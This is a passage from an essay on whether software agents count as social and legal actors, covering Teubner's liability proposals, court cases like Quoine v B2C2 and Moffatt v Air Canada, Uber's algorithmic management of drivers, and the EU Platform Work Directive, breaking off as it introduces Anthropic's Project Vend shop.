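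The French sociologist Bruno Latour (1947–2022) set a lower threshold for such partners. He calls anything an actant if it changes what others do and resists their attempts to explain it with existing knowledge. An actant needs no empathy or understanding, so even dough that fails to rise can count as one. Teubner's example is the computer Deep Blue playing chess against a person. But Teubner thinks Latour admits too much, and would limit successful interaction to things that can handle at least rudimentary meaning, in practice adaptable software and domesticated animals. In *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2019), the legal sociologist Bora, who supports Teubner, reports a similar complaint by his colleague Florian Muhle, that Latour's approach leaves the concept of an actor empty.

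Actants cannot do much alone, so Latour adds hybrids, which are associations of people and machines whose actions cannot be divided between the members. The people contribute their ability to talk and negotiate, and the machine contributes behavior that the people cannot predict. Suppose the bakery's owner approves orders that the agent drafts based on her past approvals. After a year, the bakery has settled preferences among suppliers that cannot be attributed to the owner or the agent alone.

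Teubner compares the hybrid to a company to answer the objection that it adds nothing because its human members do all the visible acting. Managers do all the visible acting in a company too, he argues, but they act for the company and not for themselves. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a company has articles of association that determine whose acts count as its own, and a register in which strangers can look this up. The owner and her agent have neither. Teubner also makes the strong claim that a hybrid develops its own view of the world and its own political interests, but he supports it only with the analogy to companies.

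Teubner is more convincing on where such actors appear. Latour imagines one collective that admits or rejects new members, but Teubner points out that who counts as an actor already varies between areas of life. Social movements are powerful in politics but have no legal personality. Some economists deny that firms act at all, yet courts grant them constitutional rights. The bakery's agent could likewise be a trading partner to the miller, a piece of equipment to the tax office, and a boss to a baker who wants Saturday off.

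### Whether language models process meaning

Luhmann's distinction between manipulating symbols and forming meaning has become harder to apply now that software replies in fluent prose. Esposito, whose theory Nieto combined with Marx's, speaks of "artificial communication". A user who asks an algorithm a question cannot predict its answer, just as they could not predict a person's, but the surprise comes from the choices of the many people whose texts were used to train it. She calls this virtual double contingency because only the user experiences uncertainty.

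Zönnchen and colleagues ask whether language models also process meaning in Luhmann's sense, which would require them to select one possibility in view of others. A system that does this must be able to apply the distinction between itself and its environment to its own operations, which Luhmann calls re-entry. The immune system, for example, distinguishes the body's cells from invaders but cannot observe itself doing so. Zönnchen and colleagues conclude that language models have a similar limit. The models absorb patterns that no programmer chose, which gives them some independence from their makers. But they compute without thinking or communicating, and their users supply the meaning.

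Zönnchen and colleagues therefore disagree with writers on both sides. Reichel, Watson and Romic, and Lovasz have described technology, or ChatGPT in particular, as autopoietic or close to it. Zönnchen and colleagues reply that none of them explains how a machine would reflect on its own boundary. By contrast, Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and Murray Shanahan deny that language models mean anything, partly because the models cannot check their words against the world. Zönnchen and colleagues accept the conclusion but not this reason, because on Luhmann's account minds have no direct access to the world either. They also think that calling the models "stochastic parrots" underrates them. Researchers who trained a model only on lists of moves from a board game found that it had formed an internal representation of the board.

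The weak point of their position is that it offers no test for re-entry. They describe, as speculation, a model that asks how it draws its distinctions and then changes its processing accordingly. They regard the questions that existing models write about their own reasoning as merely the most plausible continuation of the text. It seems they could explain anything a language model wrote in this way, although they don't rule out re-entry in the future.

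Who counts as an actor doesn't depend on this. Zönnchen and colleagues agree with Esposito that a person and a model can communicate even if only one of them makes sense of anything. Teubner's argument requires only that such communication is possible. When the baker reads that he cannot have Saturday off, he takes the message as a refusal and responds to it, whatever happened inside the model.

### Description without criticism

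A theory this accommodating may leave no grounds for objecting to anything. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued with Luhmann from 1971 onwards, made this criticism in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). Luhmann assumes from the start that people and society are environments for each other, whereas earlier critics of modern life would have considered this a catastrophe and wanted to know how it came about.

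The objection is particularly serious for the subject of alienation. Luhmann cannot describe people as alienated from society, because in his theory they were never part of it. When the baker has to ask the agent instead of the owner for a Saturday off, one sequence of communications has, in Luhmann's terms, replaced another, and both work. Habermas can explain why the second is worse. He holds that anyone who says something to another person implicitly claims to be truthful and justified, and owes reasons if challenged. A refusal that nobody has to defend does not meet this standard.

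Luhmann's defenders can reply that people have more freedom outside society than they would as parts of it, since a part exists for the sake of the whole. Luhmann also addressed the danger of politics taking over the rest of social life. His 1965 study, described in *Between social science and cognitive science* (Langford, 2025), argues that fundamental rights prevent this. Teubner later extended the idea beyond the state. In his recent work, fundamental rights and what he calls counter-rights protect people's bodies and minds against any impersonal process that tends to expand, including economic ones. If the agent keeps the wage bill low by changing shifts at short notice, and the bakers' sleep and families suffer, Teubner can identify what is expanding and whom it harms.

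Habermas's objection therefore succeeds against Luhmann's theory taken alone, but Teubner avoids much of it by adding the premise that the integrity of body and mind deserves protection. Hardly anyone would reject this premise, but it fits injuries to individuals better than the loss of relationships between them. A baker who sleeps well, earns enough and no longer has anyone to talk to at work has lost what Maguire cares about, and it isn't obvious that a right to bodily and mental integrity would help him.

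### The responsibility gap and three risks

Lawyers have a more urgent reason to ask whether software acts. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can no longer, even in principle, predict what the machines will do. Since it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control, there will be a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly answer for some harms. Bora adds that in law, responsibility can disappear between the programmer, the program and the operator when everyone has taken all the care their role requires.

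Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, wants to close the gap by recognising some software as an actor in private law. He looks for the point at which someone has delegated a decision under uncertainty, and sets three conditions:

1. The program has to decide between alternatives.
2. It has to make the decision by optimising several criteria.
3. A programmer can neither explain its behaviour afterwards nor predict it, and can only correct it after the event.

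He deliberately leaves out consciousness, empathy and even the ability to learn. A program that reorders flour whenever the stock falls below ten sacks does not qualify, but the language-model agent that weighs waste against keeping the shelves full and chooses which mill to buy from almost certainly does.

The proposed legal status is partial. Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, shows that German law already grants partial status in other cases. An unborn child can inherit, and an association of flat owners has legal capacity for some purposes. A software agent would have only the capacities needed to act for someone else. It could conclude a contract in its principal's name, as an employee does, and its mistakes could count as breaches of duty for which the principal has to pay. It would own nothing and have no interests of its own to protect.

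This covers only the first of the risks Teubner distinguishes. He and the legal scholar Anna Beckers worked out the liability rules for all of them. The table summarises these rules.

| Risk | How the harm arises | Status of the software | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Someone delegates a task and the agent decides wrongly | Limited legal person acting for a principal | The user or operator |
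| Association | People and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions | Member of a human-machine association | The firms and people behind the association, according to their benefit and control |
| Network | Connected programs cause harm together that none would cause alone | Element of a risk pool | A fund paid for by the industry |

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, illustrate the autonomy risk with a Hong Kong investor who sued over a computer called K1. It was supposed to gauge investors' mood from online sources and predict American share futures. It did well in simulations but lost him over $20 million in one day in February 2018. Beckers and Teubner say that under current law nobody is liable for such a loss if the humans involved did their duty. They would make the software's user liable, because whoever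 delegates a decision takes on the risk that it will be wrong. Manufacturers would remain liable for defects in design and production.

Beckers and Teubner illustrate the association risk with an example adapted from the Panama Papers, in which journalists used software to sort a huge leak of documents about offshore companies. If such a team wrongly accused someone, it might be impossible to tell whether the journalists or the software made the mistake. Beckers and Teubner would attribute the accusation to the association as a whole and divide the compensation among those behind it, although a company that coordinates the whole network by contract would have to pay first. In *Digital Personhood?*, Teubner also suggests that the association, rather than its human member, could be the party to a contract.

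The network risk concerns cases such as trading programs that trigger one another in a stock market crash. No individual culprit exists, so a regulator would define a pool and collect contributions from the industry. The model is the American Superfund, which pays for cleaning up polluted land.

Teubner rejects the simpler solution of strict liability, under which the operator of a dangerous thing pays for the damage it does even if nobody was at fault. He argues that these rules were made for lawful activities that sometimes go wrong physically. Agents typically fail by making bad decisions, and a court can often tell that a decision was wrongful only by weighing the interests on both sides, as with an insulting statement or an unfair business practice. Strict liability also usually excludes purely financial loss, which trading and contracting agents tend to cause.

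### Two cases and a statute

*Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020, concerned trades that programs had made with each other at absurd prices. In April 2017, after an oversight in updating its systems, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had its own program stop posting prices, and the market emptied. The exchange's software then registered two customers who had traded on credit as lacking collateral, and began to sell their bitcoin for ether at whatever price was on offer. A program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold them ether at ten bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. Its author had included this fallback price in case market data were missing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

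Quoine argued that the contracts were void because one side had made a mistake and the other knew it. But no human knew of the trades when they were made. The majority of the judges therefore examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended between writing the program and the trades. They found that he had not expected to profit from a mistake of this kind, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for breaking its agreement with B2C2. The majority relied on the fact that the program was deterministic and did only what its author had written. Such a program would not have met Teubner's third condition, so the case doesn't contradict his proposal.

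The majority's method, which examines what the programmer had in mind, would be much less useful for a language-model agent. Nobody writes such an agent's fallback price, so the inquiry would often find nothing, and the party that gained from an obvious error could keep its gain. Giving the agent legal status would not solve this unless the law also specified what it means for an agent to know something. In his dissent, Jonathan Mance proposed asking whether any reasonable trader, on learning of the circumstances, would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. A court could apply this test to trades made by any kind of software, without recognizing a new legal person.

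The Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) arose after the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

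Teubner's rules would also have given Moffatt his money, because a principal is liable for what its helper does. The tribunal instead found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have avoided liability on that ground, but under Teubner's rules it would still have to pay. The case also shows how a company might use the idea of software as an actor to try to shift blame onto the software.

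Section 14 of the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act takes a simpler approach, letting programs form contracts without any human awareness. Teubner explains that it is meant to stop companies from escaping a contract by saying that no human intended it. He thinks it forces lawyers either to credit the program with an intention or to admit that there was none, though in practice they seem able to live with this dilemma. German lawyers had earlier faced a similar problem with automatic ticket machines. Some decided that merely boarding a tram could bind the passenger to pay, which lowered the mental requirements for a contract without having to treat the machine as a person.

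### Whether the status is needed

The legal theorist Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, argues that partial legal status is neither necessary nor suitable. She denies that anything about legal status follows from sociology. Even if Teubner is right that people and algorithms form a social system, she says, ecosystems would also need legal personhood if every such system did, and she would rather give legal capacity to forests and ponds than to software. She also argues that collective responsibility does not require a new status, since product liability applies to manufacturers whatever their legal form and does not make them persons.

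She also objects to Teubner's use of "autonomy" to mean unpredictability. In private law, the word means the ability to arrange one's own affairs responsibly, and a program can be unpredictable without having that ability. Unpredictability is a technical risk of the kind that engineers and drivers deal with all the time.

Auer's central argument is that the threat of liability can discourage human agents from exceeding their authority but can't discourage software, which has no money and doesn't fear losing any. She argues that people who want software to stay within its authority should program it that way, which she thinks should not be difficult with systems as intelligent as Teubner imagines. Her claim about the difficulty now looks wrong, as Hadfield and Koh's comparison with drafting contracts suggests, but her main argument doesn't depend on it, because threatening software with damages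 is pointless even if programming it correctly is hard.

Under Teubner's proposal, however, the principal pays, not the agent, and the principal does respond to incentives. He also argues from equal treatment. If the bakery employs a clerk who sends a customer the wrong order, German law makes the bakery liable for the clerk's fault even if the owner supervised him perfectly. If she replaces the clerk with an agent, she may escape liability by showing that she took care herself. She would then save the clerk's wages and shift a risk to her customers. Auer answers that comparing human and digital helpers makes no sense, since only the human can be moved to behave better. But the unfairness lies in treating two businesses and their customers differently when the customers lose the same amount either way.

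Auer also challenges the idea of a gap. She notes that most accidents leave the victim without compensation, and that the law intends this because otherwise people could hardly do anything. An uncompensated loss therefore does not by itself prove that there is a gap. She is right, so Teubner and Matthias need to explain why victims should not bear particular losses themselves. The equal-treatment argument provides a reason where software replaces a person whose employer would have been liable. It is less useful where agents do something that no employee ever did, such as changing the price of a loaf forty times a day.

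On balance, Teubner has the better case about who should pay, but Auer has the better case about what the law needs to make them do so. A legislature could say in one sentence that operators answer for an agent's decisions as they would for an employee's, without granting the agent even partial personhood. Courts can also do much of this without a statute. Gruber describes a 2009 German case in which a woman used her husband's eBay account to offer an imitation Cartier necklace. He had left his password in a desk she could open, and the Federal Court of Justice held that he had to be treated as if he had acted himself. Teubner would call this reasoning a fiction, as he does when lawyers treat an agent's contracts as the operator's own declarations, but partial personhood for software is also a construction, and a more complicated one.

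### Electronic persons and the law in 2026

In February 2017 the European Parliament went further, asking the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics protested in an open letter the following year. They thought that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and would let manufacturers avoid liability. The second objection is stronger, because a robot can pay only with assets that someone gives it. A manufacturer could provide a small sum and leave the victims to share it.

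Beckers and Teubner also reject electronic persons, at least for now. They argue that full personhood would suit only software that acted in its own interest, and that where many programs interact, it would create many electronic persons with no way to tell which was at fault. The European Parliament changed its mind in 2020, when it stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal to make it easier for victims to prove fault in AI cases.

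At the European level, that leaves the new Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that result from what a system learns after its sale, and courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. For someone injured by a robot, this closes much of the gap without treating software as an actor. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not compensate purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt, the Hong Kong investor or the customers whose bitcoin the exchange sold. Teubner's complaint about strict liability applies to the directive almost word for word.

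Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in statutes that also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment. The statutes therefore exclude both groups of new actors that Teubner discussed in 2006. Since January 2026, California has instead barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. This blocks the excuse that Air Canada seemed to be making, but it creates no new liability, so a claimant must still show that the defendant was negligent or liable on some other ground.

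### Status and control

Teubner opens his case for legal status by saying that autonomous decisions by software mean a massive loss of human control. The status he proposes accepts this loss and assigns liability for it. Some critics will see this as a surrender, and they can use Marx's account of fetishism to argue that a law attributing a contract to an agent seems to hide the people who own the agent and profit from it. This danger would be serious with full electronic persons, but it is smaller with partial status because a principal is directly answerable for every act of the agent.

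Making the principal pay has some effect on control. If the bakery's owner knows that every promise the agent makes will bind her, she has a reason to limit what it may promise and to read its log more often. But she may still be unable to understand the agent. If she cannot find out why it orders from a mill two hundred kilometres away, she may buy insurance instead. Her suppliers and customers would then be safe from loss, but the agent would go on as before. Rules for associations could even weaken control. They help the victim by sparing the court from finding out who did what, but that finding might have shown somebody how to prevent the next mistake. Advocates of meaningful human control, by contrast, want people to be able to trace each outcome to a human who understood the system.

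Liability also fails to address most of the bakers' complaints. A baker whom the agent turns down without a conversation has suffered no damage that a court could measure. It makes no difference to him whether the law regards the agent as a person, a tool or a part of the firm. He would gain more from a right to hear the reasons for the refusal, or to have the owner reconsider it.

The fund would do more for control than any other part of the proposal. Beckers and Teubner would allow the regulator in charge of it to order firms to make automated operations reversible, put barriers between connected systems, slow them down and, as a last resort, shut them off. These powers change what the software does and can benefit people who neither own it nor trade with it. This part of the proposal does not treat the software as a person of any kind. In 2018 Teubner wrote that all three solutions involve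 limited legal personhood, but by 2023 he and Beckers reserved it for agents that act for a principal. A parliament could give a regulator these powers without deciding whether an agent is an actor.

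## Couriers and drivers managed by software

A driver for the ride-hailing company Uber can do the job without speaking to anyone at the firm. Software offers him trips, sets his pay, tracks his car and may shut him out of his account. Researchers call this algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign, price, monitor, rate and end people's work. The bakery's staff knew the owner whose agent booked their shifts, but platform workers often deal only with the software. Platforms keep detailed records, and drivers have used data protection law to obtain them, so the evidence here is better than for most claims about alienation.

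### One shift

A driver in London might pay for his own car, fuel and insurance, and log in and out whenever he likes. Not every platform has given its workers that freedom. Deliveroo's couriers in Italy used to book shifts in advance, and the software let those with better scores for reliability and for working at peak times choose first.

A British employment tribunal ruled that the time Uber drivers spend waiting for a trip counts as working time, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2021, but Uber still pays only for the drive to the pick-up and the trip itself. Binns, Stein and colleagues calculate in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) that drivers averaged £29.46 an hour between 2020 and 2024 on Uber's definition of working time, and £15.98 on the tribunal's. Both figures are before the driver's costs.

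Uber's matching system collects nearby passengers and drivers over a short interval, then matches the whole group at once. A driver who is offered a trip sees a price and can decline, but he doesn't know why he was offered it or whether refusing will count against him later. One driver told Binns and colleagues that when offers stop after he has refused two, he wonders "Is the system trying to ignore me?" and accepts whatever comes next. The researchers did not establish that Uber punishes refusals, though drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more trips.

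Until 2023, Uber based fares on time and distance and took a fixed share, most recently 25 per cent. It then introduced dynamic pricing, first in London and by that summer across the country. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using the location, the time of day, the likelihood that either will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber's chief executive told investors the aim was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

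The app collects data throughout the shift. A driver who asks Uber for his records typically receives 40 to 45 files. WageIndicator's *April 2023 - Ola / Drivers* describes a case in which drivers for Ola, a rival company, demanded to know how their fraud probability scores and "earning profiles" worked. Passengers also rate drivers, and the Dutch data protection authority says that Uber's computers sometimes permanently closed the accounts of those with low ratings. Uber denies this.

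Uber drivers receive a weekly statement of their earnings. It used to show what each passenger had paid, but Uber removed that figure after introducing dynamic pricing, and it forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. Since about the end of 2024, the statement has shown Uber's average share of fares for the week, but not its share of each trip. When one driver complained about his share of a fare, he was told that he had seen the price in advance and accepted it. So within the app, drivers can refuse a trip but have little means of disputing how the software treats them.

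### Pay under dynamic pricing

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford obtained their data through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. It requested the records of 258 British drivers who had volunteered, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers also helped to choose what the researchers measured.

After adjustment for inflation, average pay per hour logged in fell about 14 per cent, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Pay per hour on Uber's definition fell only 3 per cent, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from longer unpaid waiting rather than lower pay for driving. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. The drivers blamed recruitment, and one spoke of "10,000 new drivers on the road". Extra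 drivers cost Uber very little, and it could also have taken them on under the old fixed tariff.

Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Uber's share of the fare also began to vary. The mean stayed at 25 per cent, as the company says, but the median rose to 29 per cent. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and made a loss on others. It took its largest share from the most expensive fares, on which drivers earned less per minute.

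Binns and colleagues calculate that Uber kept £8.47 per hour of a driver's trips, before its other costs, between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 after it introduced dynamic pricing, a rise of 38 per cent. They don't say whether they adjusted these figures for inflation, which was high during this time, so the real increase may be smaller.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether pay had become harder to predict. They trained statistical models on more than 60 facts about each trip, such as distance and time of day. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and a score below 0 means they were worse than guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues infer that drivers' accumulated knowledge of which trips pay well may no longer help them. But a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for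 2024, so drivers could presumably learn the new pattern in time. A model trained on trips from 2019, long before dynamic pricing, also scored 0.83 for 2024, so the low score for 2023 may partly reflect the model or changes in Uber's records.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. Drivers who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be unhappier with Uber than the rest of its roughly 100,000 British drivers. The finding about Uber's variable share is firmer because it follows directly from the new method of pricing.

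Other data point the same way but vary widely. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 American drivers. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, of which the driver received $13.60 in base pay, plus $2.82 in tips. The remainder includes fees as well as Uber's earnings. In 2026 a foundation, Stichting WIE International, began a class action in the Netherlands on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites preliminary estimates by the economic consultancy Oxera that Uber's automated decisions left 66.7 per cent of the British drivers in its data worse off, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data the proportion was 48 per cent, so even on the claimant's figures about half of the Dutch drivers did not lose.

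### Dismissal and the symbolic review

Several British drivers lost their Uber accounts after the company accused them of fraud. Nobody at Uber spoke to them or asked for their side, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023 - Uber / Drivers*. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of that law protects people from being seriously affected by decisions that software makes alone.

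Uber replied that people had taken these decisions. Its software flagged suspicious activity, a specialist team in Kraków investigated, and two of its members had to agree before they closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, as the Dutch law firm De Clercq explains. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that the team's part was "much more than a purely symbolic act" and had given no examples of the team talking to a suspended driver before deciding. The court held that software alone had dismissed three of the drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

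Even when two trained investigators must agree on a decision, they may have no reason to disagree with the software if they see only what it flagged and never hear from the driver. The appeal court therefore asked what the reviewers had actually done, and found Uber's description of the procedure insufficient.

The court also ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the dismissals and, in general terms, how much weight each had. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, welcomes the explanations but criticises the court for requiring them only when software decides alone. A person who makes the final decision may still rely heavily on a score. A company could therefore owe a driver less of an explanation if it involved a person just enough that the software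 no longer decided alone.

The drivers did not get their information quickly after winning. According to Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions and dismissals between 2018 and 2022. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, according to a report on the site of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It maintains that suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed accounts permanently without human review.

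Italian authorities had reached similar conclusions about couriers. At the end of 2020 a court in Bologna held that Deliveroo's system for booking shifts discriminated against some of its couriers, because it lowered their scores for late cancellations whatever the reason, including illness or a strike. The court noted that Deliveroo made a few exceptions, such as for a fault in the platform, so it could take reasons into account when it wanted to. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, owned by the delivery platform Glovo, partly because couriers had no proper way to reach a human or contest the software's decisions. It fined Deliveroo on similar grounds soon afterwards.

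### What flexible hours are worth

Many people choose this work because they can decide when to do it, and the best-known study suggests they value this highly. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and colleagues (2019) used the hourly earnings of American Uber drivers to estimate the lowest pay each would accept at a given time. That amount varies a great deal. A parent, for example, would want more pay to drive when the children come home from school. Drivers who can log off at such times gain the difference between what they earn in the hours they do drive and the least they would have accepted. Chen and colleagues estimate this gain is more than twice the gain drivers would get from less flexible work.

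One of the paper's four authors worked for Uber, but its reasoning doesn't depend on trusting the company. The estimate covers only pay and timing, not whether drivers object to how the software manages them. It also uses data from before Uber introduced dynamic pricing in Britain. Under the old tariff, British drivers could already choose their hours, and they knew Uber's share of each fare. The value of flexible hours is therefore a good reason to let drivers log in when they like, but it doesn't justify hiding the fare.

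Dutch judges have also given weight to this freedom. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to treat all Uber drivers as employees and found that the six drivers in the case were self-employed, because they had invested in their own cars, chose when to work and which rides to accept, and bore the business risks, NL Times reports. Drivers had joined the appeal on Uber's side. A lower court had ruled the other way in 2021, citing the app's limits on refusing rides.

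The freedom to choose one's hours is worth less to someone who needs the money badly. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, cites a French survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. That average equals nine hours a day, seven days a week, which leaves little room to choose when to work.

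*The Paradox of Agency*, a theoretical essay, goes further and argues that the choice itself is insignificant. It claims that gig workers choose freely only among options that a system fixed in advance, so their alienation lies in having plenty of choices that change nothing. This fits the choice between two offers whose prices the driver cannot influence, but not the choice of hours, which matters to a driver with a small child, for example, because it changes the driver's day whether or not it changes the system.

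Workers may also want both flexibility and more say. Binns and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Nicholas Martindale, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell, in which British platform workers strongly supported labour rights and representation. They also cite an ethnographic study of the delivery company Wolt, where couriers found the software's management less harsh than Uber's. Both companies manage workers by algorithm, so harshness seems to depend partly on how a company sets up its system.

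### Marx's four kinds of estrangement

Of the four kinds of estrangement that Marx described in 1844, the evidence best supports estrangement from the product. The product of a trip is a fare and a record of the driver's behaviour. Uber keeps a larger share of the more valuable fares, and claimants in the Dutch class action allege that the company trains its pricing and matching software on drivers' data. If that is right, drivers help to build the system that sets their future pay, which is close to Marx's idea of a product that becomes a power over its maker. The comparison is imperfect because drivers often own their cars, the main tool of the trade, whereas Marx's factory workers owned none of the machinery.

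The evidence on whether drivers are estranged from the work itself is mixed. Unlike mill hands, drivers decide when to start and may refuse a trip. But they can't find out how the software sets their price, and what they have learned about good places and times may lose its value after an update. The findings of Chen and colleagues count against the broad claim that the work feels imposed, while drivers' remarks to Binns and colleagues support a narrower claim about pay and the allocation of trips.

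None of these studies supports the claim that platform workers lose their species-being, the capacity for free and conscious activity. They don't examine whether driving or carrying food could be worth doing for its own sake, or whether the app has made it less so. A driver for an ordinary minicab office could be just as bored. If anything, the British drivers showed a good deal of this capacity when they met to work out what Uber's records meant.

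There is better evidence that drivers are estranged from other people, though not in every relationship. When Uber dismisses a driver without a conversation, it has treated him only as an account. Drivers waiting for the same jobs compete with one another, and an offer one refuses will go to somebody else. Yet drivers have formed unions, pooled their records and gone to court together. Dynamic pricing may even have brought them closer to passengers. When Uber took a fixed percentage of the fare, drivers earned more from higher fares and had little reason to side with passengers. Now a driver may gain nothing from a higher fare, and one concluded that Uber was "robbing us and the customer".

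These harms come mostly from how the companies use the software and much less from its autonomy. People at Uber decided not to pay for waiting, to hide the passenger's fare and to have the investigators in Kraków work without any real conversation with the drivers. Deliveroo decided which reasons for a missed shift would count. Before the change in 2023, Uber already used software to assign trips, but drivers knew how it calculated their pay. When drivers demanded explanations, Uber and Ola cited trade secrets, which suggests that there were explanations they could have given.

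The software's autonomy still plays a part. No human office could set a separate fare and wage for every trip in London, and a learned pricing model may produce individual prices that its engineers would struggle to justify. Automation also makes it easier to treat drivers badly, since a manager who ignored thousands of explanations would at least have to receive them. But nothing in the record suggests that Uber's software escaped the company's control and began to serve some aim of its own. The drivers lack control over software that the company can change. Marx's account of the factory owner describes this problem better than any theory of runaway machines.

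### The Platform Work Directive

If the harm lies in how companies use the software, a law could reduce it without banning the software. The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 for this purpose. It applies to platforms that organise people's paid work and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them, including platforms for cleaning, care and translation as well as driving. According to the European Commission, about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms.

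The directive first addresses employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The facts matter more than the wording of the contract, but each country assesses them under its own law. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that for people already working through a platform on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date. A driver recognised as an employee may gain a minimum wage and sick pay, which could help him more than any explanation of an algorithm.

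Its main rules on algorithmic management also protect the self-employed:

- **Information.** A platform must tell workers which automated systems it uses, what decisions they take or support, and the main factors they weigh.
- **Forbidden data.** It may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect personal data while he is off duty.
- **Human oversight.** At least every two years it must evaluate how these systems affect workers. The people who oversee them need the training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.
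- **Human decisions.** A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- **Human review.** A worker can ask for an explanation of a decision and for a review, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.

The rights to explanation and review cover decisions that software supports but does not make. This closes the gap that Metikoš found in the GDPR as the Amsterdam court read it. The dismissed drivers would have been entitled to written reasons even if the Kraków team had done its work properly. The rules on pricing are weaker. A platform must disclose the main factors in its prices, but software may still set a different price for every trip.

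All of this depends on national law, because a directive binds governments, and a driver generally cannot rely on it against a private company until the government has passed legislation. Most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. At the end of October, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) found that no country had fully transposed the directive into national law, and in late November Human Rights Watch counted three. A count by EUobserver, reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* by the Hungarian news site 444 (2026), found that four of the 27 member states had done so by the deadline. These were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

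Some workers in the remaining countries already have partial protection. Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes, for example, that Spain introduced a presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium did so in 2023. The Commission can bring late governments before the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. The platform work directive will not help the drivers in the Oxford study, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

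## A shop and a café run by an agent

Uber's software applies policies that people at the company chose. An owner can also give a language-model agent a goal, a budget and a shop, and let it set the policies. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up founded by two Swedes, has done this several times since 2025 to test how well AI systems run real businesses. Its shops and café are the closest real equivalents to the imaginary bakery.

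### The fridge in Anthropic's office

The first shop was a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and a tablet for payment in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how one of these models ran it for about a month in the spring of 2025. The staff called the agent Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered messages on Slack from its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

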